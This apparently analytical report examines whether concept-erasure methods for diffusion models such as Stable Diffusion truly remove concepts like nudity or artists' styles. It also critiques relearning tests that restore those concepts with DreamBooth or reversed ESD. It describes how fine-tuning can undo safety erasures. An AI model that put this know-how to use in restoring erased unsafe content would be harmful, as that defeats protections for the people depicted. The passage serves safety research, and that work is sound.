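# Relearning speed as a test of whether diffusion models have forgotten an erased concept

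## How concept erasure and relearning tests work

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. The most studied one, Stable Diffusion, was trained on billions of captioned images from the internet, including pornography and the work of living artists. Concept erasure changes such a model after training so that it stops generating a chosen concept, such as nudity, a painter's style, or a person's likeness. In this report, "original model" means the model before erasure, and "erased model" means the model after it.

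Erasure is an alternative to two older ways of preventing a model from producing unwanted images. The first release of Stable Diffusion included a filter that censored images it classed as unsafe, but users could switch it off because the code and weights were public. For version 2.0, the developers filtered the training data and trained the model again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Erasure needs perhaps a thousand small training steps, and some methods need none. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the best-known methods and claimed that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights."

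A user who has the weights can also train them further, though, as researchers do in relearning tests. They fine-tune the erased model, which means training it briefly on a few pictures of the erased concept, and count the training steps until it can generate the concept again. If this takes few steps, that may be evidence that the model never lost the concept, depending on what erasure changes inside the model and how much a few pictures can teach by themselves.

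### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion uses a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) describe in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and its decoder can expand a latent back into pixels. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Generation starts from a latent of random noise. At each step, a network called the U-Net uses the prompt's vectors to estimate the noise in the latent, and the sampler removes some of it. After the last step, often the fiftieth, the decoder turns the latent into the picture.

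Training teaches the U-Net to make that estimate. The procedure takes a training image, encodes it as a latent $z$, picks a random time step $t$ and mixes in a matching amount of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$. The U-Net receives $z_t$, the time step and the encoded caption $c$, and has to predict the noise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

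Here $\theta$ stands for the U-Net's weights and $\epsilon_\theta$ for its noise prediction. The loss is the squared distance between the added noise and the predicted noise. To predict the noise accurately, the network has to infer what the picture underneath probably looks like. Given the caption "a church", for example, it can distinguish smudges that belong to a steeple from noise.

The caption gets into the U-Net through cross-attention layers. Each layer computes queries $Q$ from the image features, and keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text vectors:

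$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad K = W_K c, \quad V = W_V c$$

($d$ is the length of a key vector and only keeps the numbers in range.) Each location in the image compares its query with the key of every token and takes in the values of the tokens that match, so the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ determine what a word does to the image. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the U-Net has these layers at several resolutions, so a word can affect the layout of a picture as well as its details.

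Cross-attention layers hold only part of what a model has learned about how a thing looks. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar images of cars made from different prompts. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while the self-attention layers, in which parts of the image attend to each other, contributed either way. Some of what the model has learned about cars is therefore stored in layers that don't take the prompt as input, and an erasure method can miss it.

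One more piece of machinery matters for erasure. At generation time the U-Net usually runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

This is classifier-free guidance. The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift.

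### Three places to erase

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, reverses the pull. It keeps one copy of the original model frozen, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy, with weights $\theta$. The second copy generates a half-finished latent from a prompt that names the concept. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that latent twice, with the prompt and without it, and the method combines the two predictions into a target for the second copy:

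$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the same as in guidance, but it is subtracted instead of added. At strength $\eta = 1$, the concept's name moves the picture as far away from the concept as it previously moved it closer. The procedure needs no images, because the target is computed from the original model's predictions for the concept. It runs for 1,000 steps, with one sample per step.

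ESD has two main variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and mostly affects prompts that name the concept, so it suits erasing an artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers of the U-Net and affects a wider range of prompts, so it suits erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In both variants, the objective sets what the network predicts when given the concept's name, but has no term measuring whether the weights could still generate the concept in some other way.

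Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do without training altogether. Their method, UCE, replaces each matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ (the $W_K$ and $W_V$ of the cross-attention layers) with the matrix $W$ that solves

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

$E$ is the set of concepts to erase and $P$ the set to preserve. The first sum moves the output for an erased concept to a new target $v_i^*$, and the second holds the outputs for preserved concepts where they were. For an artist's name the target is the old output for a neutral word, "art". For nudity it is the old output for an empty prompt. Since this is a least-squares problem, a formula gives the answer directly. Put the text vectors of the erased concepts side by side as the columns of a matrix $C_E$, those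 of the preserved concepts as the columns of $C_P$, and the new targets as the columns of $V^*$. Then

$$W = \left(V^* C_E^T + W^{\text{old}} C_P C_P^T\right)\left(C_E C_E^T + C_P C_P^T\right)^{-1}$$

The edit takes less than a minute. Afterwards, the artist's name sends roughly the same signal into the U-Net as the word "art". UCE leaves the rest of the U-Net unchanged, so it is closer to relabelling a concept than to deleting it.

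A third family of methods alters the text encoder, so that the concept's name no longer produces the vectors that led the U-Net to draw it. The U-Net itself is unchanged and keeps whatever it had stored about drawing the concept. One example is AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against adversarial prompts, inputs optimised to bring back an erased concept. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn resisted such prompts best when it erased concepts in the text encoder.

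Researchers still compare new methods against ESD and UCE, which are three years old, but the settings they use vary. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs ESD-x for 200 iterations at ten times the original learning rate, so results reported for "ESD" in two papers may reflect different strengths of erasure. Both methods can also be applied to newer generators. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) compares its method with an earlier one that adapts the ESD loss to flow-matching models, which predict a velocity from noise towards image instead of predicting the noise. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE fits any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections.

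### Teaching a model from a handful of images

The standard tools for relearning come from a friendlier problem, that of getting a model to draw one particular dog. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, solved it with three to five photographs. DreamBooth captions each photograph "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token to which the model attaches almost no meaning, and fine-tunes the model on two losses at once. In the noise-prediction form that Liu and Zhang (2025) use in *Erased or Dormant?*, they are

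$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{inst}}, t)\rVert^2\right]}_{\text{instance loss}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z'_t, c_{\text{class}}, t)\rVert^2\right]}_{\text{prior-preservation loss}}$$

The instance loss is the ordinary training loss on the few photographs with their "[V] dog" caption. The prior-preservation loss is the same loss on pictures of ordinary dogs, $z'$, which the model generated before fine-tuning, with the caption "a dog". Without it, the model gradually loses the ability to generate other dogs and starts repeating the poses in the photographs. Ruiz and colleagues weighted the two losses equally ($\lambda = 1$) and got good results after about 1,000 steps, or five minutes on one GPU. A relearning test runs the same procedure on an erased model, using pictures of the erased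 concept instead of the dog.

DreamBooth as its inventors used it updates every layer of the U-Net. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* for language models, updates far fewer numbers. It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}, \quad r \ll \min(d,k)$$

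Training updates only $A$ and $B$. For a 768 by 768 matrix and rank $r = 4$, this is 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. $B$ starts at zero, so before the first step the model behaves exactly as it did without LoRA. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and no longer store the two matrices separately. In a relearning test, $W_0$ comes from the erased model, and everything new has to be learned through $A$ and $B$.

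Bringing a concept back with such a small addition doesn't prove that the model still had it, because even a small update can add a lot to a model. Hu and colleagues found that an update of rank one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3, whose full rank is 12,288, to new tasks.

### Suppression, removal and the argument from speed

A concept is suppressed when it no longer appears in a model's outputs but the weights still contain the information needed to generate it. It is removed when the weights are no more useful for generating it than those of a model never trained on it.

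Outputs alone can't show whether a model lacks a concept or steers around it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even from a meaningless string of letters, so either kind of model could respond to the concept's name with a coherent picture of something else. They similarly distinguish "guidance-based avoidance", which redirects the model and may leave its knowledge intact, from "destruction-based removal", which makes the concept itself improbable. The definition of removal used here differs from theirs by specifying a comparison with a model never trained on the concept, which relearning tests need.

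The usual reasoning from a relearning test goes like this:

1. A model that has stored knowledge of a concept learns the concept fast.
2. This erased model relearned the concept fast.
3. So this erased model had kept its knowledge of the concept.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Premise 1 tells us what to expect from a model that kept its knowledge, but neither premise tells us what to expect from a model that lost it. If that model would learn fast too, a fast result doesn't discriminate between them. In terms of probability, the result favours retention only as far as this ratio exceeds 1:

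$$\frac{P(\text{fast relearning} \mid \text{knowledge kept})}{P(\text{fast relearning} \mid \text{knowledge removed})}$$

Under premise 1, a model that retains an erased concept is likely to relearn it quickly. A model that has lost the concept might relearn it just as quickly, because the images used in the test also teach it. DreamBooth, for example, is designed to teach a model new subjects quickly. Ruiz and colleagues tested it on 30 specific pets and objects, including backpacks and stuffed animals. The generated images scored 0.668 for likeness to the subject, compared with 0.774 for real photographs of the same subject. If someone had first applied an erasure method for one of those backpacks to a model that had never seen it, DreamBooth would still have taught the model to generate the backpack within 1,000 steps, and this would have looked like recovery of an erased concept.

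Liu and Zhang nevertheless infer that a model has retained a concept if the concept is easy to restore. Their proposition states that if a small change to the parameters and the prompt gives the erased concept a probability above zero, the concept "is not genuinely removed". But they set no limit on "small", so a model that was never trained on the concept would also count as retaining it if a short DreamBooth run could teach it the concept. Relearning speed therefore doesn't establish their conclusion about ESD and UCE, though the conclusion may well be right, and what UCE leaves unchanged in the U-Net gives independent reason to expect it.

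Comparing the erased model with one that never trained on the concept repairs the argument. The two models should be otherwise alike and fine-tuned on the same images with the same settings. If the erased model learns the concept in fewer steps, the images can't explain the gap, because both models had them. The difference must lie in the erased model's weights, and its past training on the concept is the most likely cause. The ideal comparison is a retrained model, which repeats the original training from scratch without the concept's data. For a model the size of Stable Diffusion, that would cost about as much as training version 2.0 did, which largely explains why testers leave the comparison out.

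### Counting the steps saved

To run the comparison, researchers pause the fine-tuning at intervals, generate test images from a fixed set of prompts and count how many show the concept. That share, plotted against the number of training steps $s$, is the relearning curve $R(s)$. After choosing a threshold $\tau$, such as half of the test images, one can read off the least number of steps that reaches it:

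$$N = \min\{\,s : R(s) \geq \tau\,\}$$

Savings is the share of those steps that the erased model is spared:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{N_{\text{never-trained}} - N_{\text{erased}}}{N_{\text{never-trained}}}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a never-trained model takes 400 steps to reach the threshold and the erased model takes 100. Savings is then $(400 - 100)/400 = 0.75$. If the never-trained model takes only 120 steps, savings drops to 0.17, even though the erased model still takes 100. Savings of 0 means that the two models take the same number of steps. Savings of 1 means that the erased model passes the threshold before any fine-tuning, so the erasure did not even suppress the concept. A negative value means that the erased model is slower.

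The pauses limit how precisely savings can be measured. If the testers in the first example checked only every 50 steps, the erased model crossed the threshold between steps 51 and 100 and the never-trained model between steps 351 and 400, so savings could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.87. If the never-trained model doesn't reach the threshold within a budget of 1,000 steps, the testers can conclude only that savings exceeds 0.9.

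The idea behind relearning tests is much older than neural networks. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus wanted to measure what remains of something a person can no longer recall. He began with the example of a poem that someone learned by heart and, half a year later, seems to have forgotten. Relearning it takes fewer repetitions than learning it the first time and, he added, fewer than "a similar poem of the same length" would take now. The second comparison matters because people get better at memorising with practice, which alone might explain the faster relearning.

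Ebbinghaus memorised lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, waited between about 20 minutes and 31 days, and then relearned them to the same standard. He expressed the time saved as a percentage of the first learning time. The saving was about a third after one day and about a fifth after a month. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, write the saving as $Q = (L - L_t)/L$, where $L$ is the first learning time and $L_t$ is the relearning time after a delay $t$.

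Image models have no usable $L$, the number of steps originally needed to learn a concept. Stable Diffusion learned its concepts together in one large training run, and there is no record of how many steps it took to learn Van Gogh. The test has to use the number of steps a never-trained model needs instead, which makes the comparison with a similar, unlearned poem the closer precedent for the relearning test.

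Ebbinghaus also named two conditions for the method. First, the experimenter must be able to recognise when learning is complete, which for image models means fixing the threshold and the detector in advance. Second, the same learning under the same conditions must take about the same number of repetitions each time. Fine-tuning involves random noise and random ordering of the images, so one run per model is weak evidence.

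The size of a savings score is harder to trust than its sign, because it can change with the threshold for counting a concept as learned. Murre and Chessa prove that the threshold doesn't affect savings in human memory if learning adds strength at a steady rate and forgetting removes a fixed fraction of what the learner had built up. Erasure breaks the second condition, because the amount it leaves behind doesn't depend on the threshold testers later choose. Suppose each fine-tuning step adds 0.1 units of strength and erasure left 30 units. With a threshold of 40 units, the never-trained model needs 400 steps and the erased model needs 100, so savings is 0.75. With a threshold of 60 units, the same models need 600 and 300 steps, so savings is 0.5. If learning isn't steady either, a score of 0.75 can't mean that three quarters of the knowledge survived. Savings scores for two erasure methods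 are comparable at the same threshold, but even then the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gap between them.

### What sets the speed

Four different things can show up in the number of steps an erased model needs.

- Retained knowledge of the concept. This is what the test is looking for.
- Retained knowledge of its parts. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, observe that a model erased of nudity still knows "skin", and that this makes nudity easier to relearn. DreamBooth depends on the same effect: when Ruiz and colleagues captioned a subject with the wrong class noun, or with none, training took longer.
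- New learning from the images, which depends on how many there are, how varied they are and how high the learning rate is.
- General damage to the model. Erasure can harm much more than its target. When Lu and colleagues erased concepts by gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on them, a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52% of the test images, against 75% after UCE. A model in that state may be slow to learn anything, and its slowness can pass for removal.

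Developers can also make relearning slow on purpose. Gao and colleagues' method simulates the fine-tuning in advance and adjusts the weights in two ways. It shrinks the gradient that images of the concept produce, so each training step changes the model less. It also arranges the weights so that learning the concept damages related knowledge that the model would otherwise have kept. Such a model may relearn slowly because of these adjustments, so slow relearning alone does not prove that the concept is gone.

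Fine-tuning both models on the same images controls for new learning. The comparison controls for knowledge of the concept's parts only if the model never trained on the concept has learned the same parts. A model erased of nudity can therefore be fairly compared with one trained on clothed people and bare arms, but not with one trained only on landscapes. The comparison doesn't control for damage from erasure, since only one model went through it. Fine-tuning both models on an unrelated subject that neither was trained on can reveal this damage. If the never-trained model learns the new subject in 400 steps and the erased model needs 600, the erased model learns more slowly in general, and a savings score of 0.75 on the concept probably understates how much it kept.

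## Restoring erased objects and artist styles with DreamBooth

Liu and Zhang's *Erased or Dormant?* (May 2025) is the most direct attempt to infer retained knowledge from quick relearning. They erased ten kinds of object and the styles of five painters from Stable Diffusion 1.4, once with ESD and once with UCE. They then tried to restore each concept in two ways. One was DreamBooth, which fine-tuned the erased model on pictures of the concept. The other ran ESD in reverse and, by the paper's account, took its training target from the erased model's own predictions instead of from pictures. Both methods at least partly restored most of the concepts within 500 training steps.

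Liu and Zhang did not fine-tune a model that had never been trained on the erased concept for comparison, so DreamBooth's successes are hard to interpret. Reversed ESD could be much better evidence, provided its target came from the erased model.

### The setup

The ten objects are cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball, parachute, English springer (a spaniel) and tench (a freshwater fish). All are categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To score a model, Liu and Zhang used it to generate images of an object and calculated the percentage that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, assigned to the right category. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 0.25, which suggests 400 images per object.

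ResNet-50 can mislabel a good picture because some of ImageNet's 1,000 categories look alike. The original model scores only 6.75% on cassette players, perhaps because ImageNet also has a category for tape players.

For DreamBooth, Liu and Zhang trained the U-Net, and optionally the text encoder, for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. They used a small reference set of pictures but don't say how many. Three to five is a reasonable guess, since Ruiz and colleagues used that many when they introduced DreamBooth. Liu and Zhang also don't specify in their setup whether the erasures used ESD-x or ESD-u, which change different layers.

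Reversed ESD trained only the attention layers, for about 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. This was fewer steps than DreamBooth, but step count alone can't rank the two methods. Liu and Zhang used the Adam optimiser, which usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Over a whole run, DreamBooth could therefore move a weight by roughly 0.0005, and reversed ESD by roughly 0.002.

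### How well the objects came back

These are the average scores for all ten objects, with five of the individual results, as percentages of images that ResNet-50 recognised:

| | Original | After ESD | ESD, then DreamBooth | ESD, then reversed ESD | After UCE | UCE, then DreamBooth | UCE, then reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 74.88 | 0.48 | 46.98 | 76.68 | 11.24 | 58.25 | 48.80 |
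| French horn | 99.75 | 0.00 | 76.50 | 100.00 | 2.50 | 81.00 | 99.25 |
| English springer | 89.25 | 0.00 | 82.25 | 89.75 | 1.50 | 75.50 | 53.00 |
| Chain saw | 77.25 | 0.00 | 54.25 | 78.25 | 0.00 | 98.50 | 43.00 |
| Golf ball | 93.25 | 0.00 | 33.75 | 95.25 | 68.50 | 15.00 | 90.50 |
| Tench | 68.00 | 0.00 | 19.75 | 71.95 | 0.00 | 29.50 | 4.50 |

ESD suppressed the objects almost completely. Reversed ESD undid almost all of that suppression, while DreamBooth recovered a little under two thirds of the original score. After UCE, DreamBooth did better than reversed ESD, whose ten scores in the paper's table average 48.80%. The paper's text instead reports 59.03% for reversed ESD, which would put it slightly ahead of DreamBooth.

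DreamBooth's better result after UCE may come from its use of a new, rare word, which lets it bypass the name that UCE edited and connect the new word to whatever the rest of the U-Net still encodes about chain saws. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes the retention that the experiment is meant to demonstrate.

UCE barely erased the golf ball. The erased model passes a threshold of half the test images before any fine-tuning, so there was little to restore. *Closed Form Concept Erasure* (Zhang, 2026) also lists the golf ball as one of two objects on which UCE underperforms. The broad result still holds without golf balls. The average after UCE is then 4.87%, and it rises to 63.06% with DreamBooth and 44.17% with reversed ESD, compared with 72.83% in the original model.

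The golf ball is also the oddest result for DreamBooth. The UCE-erased model drew recognisable golf balls 68.5% of the time, but only 15% of the time after 500 steps of training on golf balls. Liu and Zhang don't specify whether the test prompts used the rare word or the ordinary name. The model may not have finished learning the rare word if they used that, or the fine-tuning may have damaged what the model could already do if they used the ordinary name. Either way, a score after DreamBooth measures more than the knowledge that survived erasure. Running DreamBooth on the original model, which is freely available, would have been an easy way to show how much the procedure itself lowers the score.

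The tench results point to the same problem. After ESD, DreamBooth restored the tench to only 19.75%, while reversed ESD restored it to 71.95%, slightly above the original model. Someone who ran only DreamBooth might conclude that ESD had removed most of what the model knew about the fish. After UCE, DreamBooth did better, reaching 29.5% while reversed ESD reached only 4.5%. A low score from one method is weak evidence of removal, because another method may do much better on the same model.

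The English springer, by contrast, recovered to 82.25% with DreamBooth after ESD. The model may have retained the breed, or it may have relearned it easily because it had been trained on many other, similar dogs. A model trained on other dogs but never on springers might also do well with a handful of photographs.

Liu and Zhang scored each restored model once, at the end of fine-tuning, which gives a single point on each relearning curve. With the threshold set at half the test images, DreamBooth restored four of the ten objects within 500 steps after ESD and six after UCE. Some may have reached the threshold after 50 steps and others after 490. Savings can't be calculated without these step counts, which are missing for both the erased models and a never-trained one.

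The paper reports how long restoration took only for the cassette player. Over three runs on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, DreamBooth averaged about 245 seconds and reversed ESD about 369. These times show that restoration takes little compute, but they don't measure how fast the model relearned, because the number of steps was fixed in advance and the runs would have taken about as long for any concept. Reversed ESD took longer despite using fewer steps, probably because each step needs several extra predictions to compute the target. The cassette player is also a poor example, because the original model generates it correctly in only 27 images out of 400. After ESD, DreamBooth brought it back to 5%, which would be 20 images.

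### Restoring an object without photographs

Reversed ESD trains the erased model so that its noise prediction for the concept's name matches this target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_a,t) + \gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right], \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Here $c$ is a prompt for the concept, such as "a photo of a church", and $c_a$ is an anchor, a related but more general prompt such as "a photo of a building". The bracketed term is the difference the word "church" makes to the prediction, which is the same shift that classifier-free guidance exaggerates. The target is the prediction for a building plus $\gamma$ times that shift. If the word still moves the picture even slightly towards churches, training strengthens the effect.

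If someone ran this on a model that had never trained on churches, the word "church" would shift its predictions in some arbitrary direction, and exaggerating that direction for 200 steps would not teach it what a church looks like. Fast restoration is therefore likely if the erased model kept the concept and very unlikely if it did not, which makes it strong evidence of retention even without a never-trained model for comparison. The anchor weakens this evidence a little, because some pictures of "a dog" show English springers, so a model that had only learned to draw dogs in general could score above zero. But an anchor like "a musical instrument" could hardly produce recognisable French horns in 100% of images.

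There is a difficulty, however. By its own formula, reversed ESD should fail on a model that ESD has erased well. Write $d$ for the shift that the concept's name produced in the original model:

$$d = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)$$

ESD trains the erased model, with weights $\theta'$, to predict $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \eta d$ when it receives the concept's name. If the training succeeds, and the predictions without a prompt stay as they were, the shift in the erased model is

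$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t) \approx -\eta d$$

Substituting this into the target for reversed ESD gives $\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c_a,t) - \gamma\eta d$. The sign is wrong, so training towards this target would move the picture further from churches. A perfect UCE edit would also block the method. If the edit gives "church" the same effect as an empty prompt, the bracketed term is zero and the model only learns to draw a building.

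The objects came back anyway, and the possible explanations differ in what they imply about retention.

The erasures may have been imperfect. ESD trains on about a thousand samples and only approximates its target, so the concept's name may still shift some latents in the old direction, too weakly to show in finished pictures. Reversed ESD would then amplify a remnant of the concept, as Liu and Zhang believe it did. If so, the result is strong evidence that the weights retained the concept.

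Alternatively, the predictions in the target may have come from the original model. In the paper's notation, the erased weights are $\theta'$ and the fine-tuned weights are $\theta''$, but the target has a plain $\theta$. Ordinary ESD computes its target with a frozen copy of the original model, so reversing only the sign would leave the original model as the source. Reversed ESD would then copy the concept from a model that has it into one that may not, and its success would be no evidence of what the erased model kept. However, Liu and Zhang write that the method uses noise-prediction signals "within the erased models", which counts against this reading.

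Liu and Zhang describe the guidance as positive, although a negative $\gamma$ would also explain the recovery after ESD, since it would make $-\gamma\eta d$ point back towards the concept. The erased model would then still have retained the concept's direction, but with the sign flipped.

The scores don't show whether the model recovered retained knowledge or copied the original model. After ESD, nine of the ten objects ended within four percentage points of the original model, and the cassette player came back about as badly as the original had drawn it. Either explanation would produce this pattern. The results after UCE are far more uneven. The French horn returned to its original level, while the tench reached only 4.5%, compared with 68% in the original model. That fits the paper's description somewhat better, since targets from the original model should have helped all ten objects,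 though 200 steps may have been too few to undo UCE's changes to some of them. A rerun that never loads the original model would resolve this. Until then, reversed ESD offers moderate evidence of retention, weaker than the experiment was designed to provide.

### Scores above the original

For the painters, Liu and Zhang used CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors and gives matching pairs similar ones. The score is the similarity between a generated image and a description such as "a Van Gogh-style painting". After ESD, the results were:

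| Painter | Original | After ESD | ESD, then DreamBooth | ESD, then reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caravaggio | 0.226 | 0.099 | 0.971 | 0.231 |
| Rembrandt | 0.186 | 0.044 | 0.870 | 0.182 |
| Andy Warhol | 0.196 | 0.096 | 0.526 | 0.198 |
| Vincent van Gogh | 0.189 | 0.055 | 0.492 | 0.191 |
| Pablo Picasso | 0.296 | 0.170 | 0.470 | 0.284 |
| Average of five | 0.219 | 0.093 | 0.666 | 0.217 |

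Reversed ESD took every style back to within 0.012 of its original score. DreamBooth overshot the original score on all five styles, and its average is three times that of the original model. Liu and Zhang say this vividly demonstrates that the styles had remained latent. But if fine-tuning only reconnected knowledge that the erased model still had, scores should return to roughly their original level. The original model scored 0.226 on Caravaggio, compared with 0.971 after DreamBooth. The excess has to come from something else, and the obvious candidate is the paintings used in the fine-tuning. Liu and Zhang themselves attribute it to the guidance that these images provide, which amounts to saying that the model learned something new from them.

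Other work on personalisation, the task for which Ruiz and colleagues built DreamBooth, suggests that such learning is likely to involve copying. *Semantic Anchoring for Robust Personalization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yang, Kim and Kim, 2025) reports that models tend to overfit when they learn a subject from a few reference images. Kim, Park and Kim describe how an overfitted model ignores the prompt and replicates those images. If a model reproduced a few memorised Caravaggios, its output would look very much like Caravaggio's work to a classifier, whether or not the model had already encoded his style.

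Copying alone doesn't explain a score as high as 0.971, though. CLIP places images and texts in different regions of its vector space, so even a real photograph with an accurate caption usually scores only around 0.3. A genuine Caravaggio would probably score about the same against the words "a Caravaggio-style painting". Two similar images can easily score above 0.9, so some of the DreamBooth scores may measure the outputs' similarity to the reference paintings rather than to the text. A score of 0.971 would then mean that the outputs are close to duplicates. The score could also be an error. In either case, it isn't comparable with the original model's 0.226.

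The style scores after UCE raise the same doubts. DreamBooth reached 0.884 for Caravaggio and 0.618 for Picasso. The scores for Van Gogh (0.293), Warhol (0.252) and Rembrandt (0.248) were much lower, and are ordinary values for a comparison between image and text. Two of the printed averages are also wrong. The paper gives 0.245 for the original model and 0.115 after UCE, but the five rows average 0.211 and 0.100. The original model's Picasso score is 0.296 in one table and 0.249 in the other, although the model was the same.

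A model can score above its original level without learning from pictures. Reversed ESD, whose formula uses no pictures of the concept, raised Rembrandt from 0.126 to 0.328 after UCE (originally 0.186) and Van Gogh from 0.109 to 0.291 (originally 0.189). After ESD, it raised the gas pump to 80%, compared with 65.75% originally. The likely reason is that $\gamma$ exaggerates the effect of the concept's name, as strong guidance does during generation, and an exaggerated gas pump is easier to recognise. DreamBooth has no such term, so when it exceeds the original score, as it did with the chain saw after UCE (98.5% against 77.25%), the pictures are the more likely cause.

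Researchers could check for copying by measuring how close each output is to its nearest reference painting. They could also prompt the model for subjects that none of the reference paintings contain, such as a motorway in Caravaggio's style. A model that had copied a few canvases would tend to fail. Success would show that the model can apply the style more generally, but not whether that ability survived the erasure or came from the fine-tuning.

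### What the results support without a never-trained model

The averages after DreamBooth, 46.98% and 58.25%, have no baseline showing how much a model could learn from the pictures alone. Suppose a model never trained on these objects went through the same 500 steps. If it reached 45%, nearly all of the recovery after ESD could be new learning. If it reached 5%, most of the recovery would have to come from knowledge the erased model had kept. The 45% and 5% are hypothetical, and Liu and Zhang's experiments don't rule out either result. Their 0.48% starting point can't serve as the baseline because it measures what the erased model drew before it saw any pictures.

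Liu and Zhang's criterion, that a "small" change can restore the concept, would be easier to test with a limit on how far the weights may move. But choosing the limit would require the same missing comparison. Restoring churches to an erased model would be evidence of retention only if it took a smaller change than teaching a model that was never trained on churches to draw them.

Tests that leave the weights unchanged support their conclusion better. Lu and colleagues tried textual inversion, which searches for a new text vector that makes a frozen model reproduce some example pictures. It brought back erased concepts in 71.2% of images after UCE, 65.9% after ESD-x and 31.8% after ESD-u. A single text vector can hold far less about a concept than the U-Net's weights, so more of the picture has to come from what the model had already learned. Some of the concept could still come from the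 example pictures, since the inventors of textual inversion also meant it for teaching models new subjects. But it restored concepts in only 0.6% of images after erasure by gradient ascent, so the pictures alone were not enough to restore a concept in every model. That comparison is imperfect, because gradient ascent also damaged the model's ability to draw other things.

Lu and colleagues also used a probe that needs no example pictures. It broadens the range of paths that generation can take, in effect by adding extra noise along the way. This alone brought the concept back in 21.9% of images after UCE, compared with 2.7% after gradient ascent. The probe involves no training, so new learning can't explain the difference. For UCE, there is therefore good evidence of suppression that doesn't depend on relearning speed. The evidence for ESD is less certain. Liu and Zhang didn't specify which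 ESD variant they used, and the gap between ESD-x and ESD-u under textual inversion suggests that the choice could matter a good deal.

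## Restoring nudity, measured at 50 to 300 training steps

Liu and Zhang scored each restored model only after the last training step. In work on meta-unlearning that appeared in 2024 and at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025, Gao and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in six ways. They fine-tuned each erased model on three sets of images and scored it after 0, 50, 100, 200 and 300 steps. They also lacked a comparison model that had never been trained on nudity, but one of their image sets contains no nudity, which partly makes up for this. They trained a second version of each erased model to relearn slowly, which affects how to interpret a slow result.

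### Six erasures and three image sets

Three of the six erased models come from ESD. ESD-u-1 and ESD-u-3 use the ESD-u variant at strengths $\eta = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, and ESD-f-3 trains every layer of the U-Net at strength 3. The other three models come from UCE, SDD (safe self-distillation) and RECE. SDD trains the model until its noise prediction with the concept's name matches its prediction without a prompt. RECE starts with UCE's edit, searches for text vectors that still make the edited model generate the concept, and edits those too, repeating the search and edit several times.

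Gao and colleagues generated the fine-tuning images with FLUX.1, a newer image generator. They made one harmful set from a single prompt for an unclothed woman, and the other from five differently worded prompts for the same subject. They made the harmless set from five prompts for a dog, a cat, a desk, a house and a tree. The appendix lists these prompts but not the number of images in each set, so readers can't calculate how many times a model trained on each image in 300 steps. The learning rate was 0.00001, ten times the rate in Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth runs.

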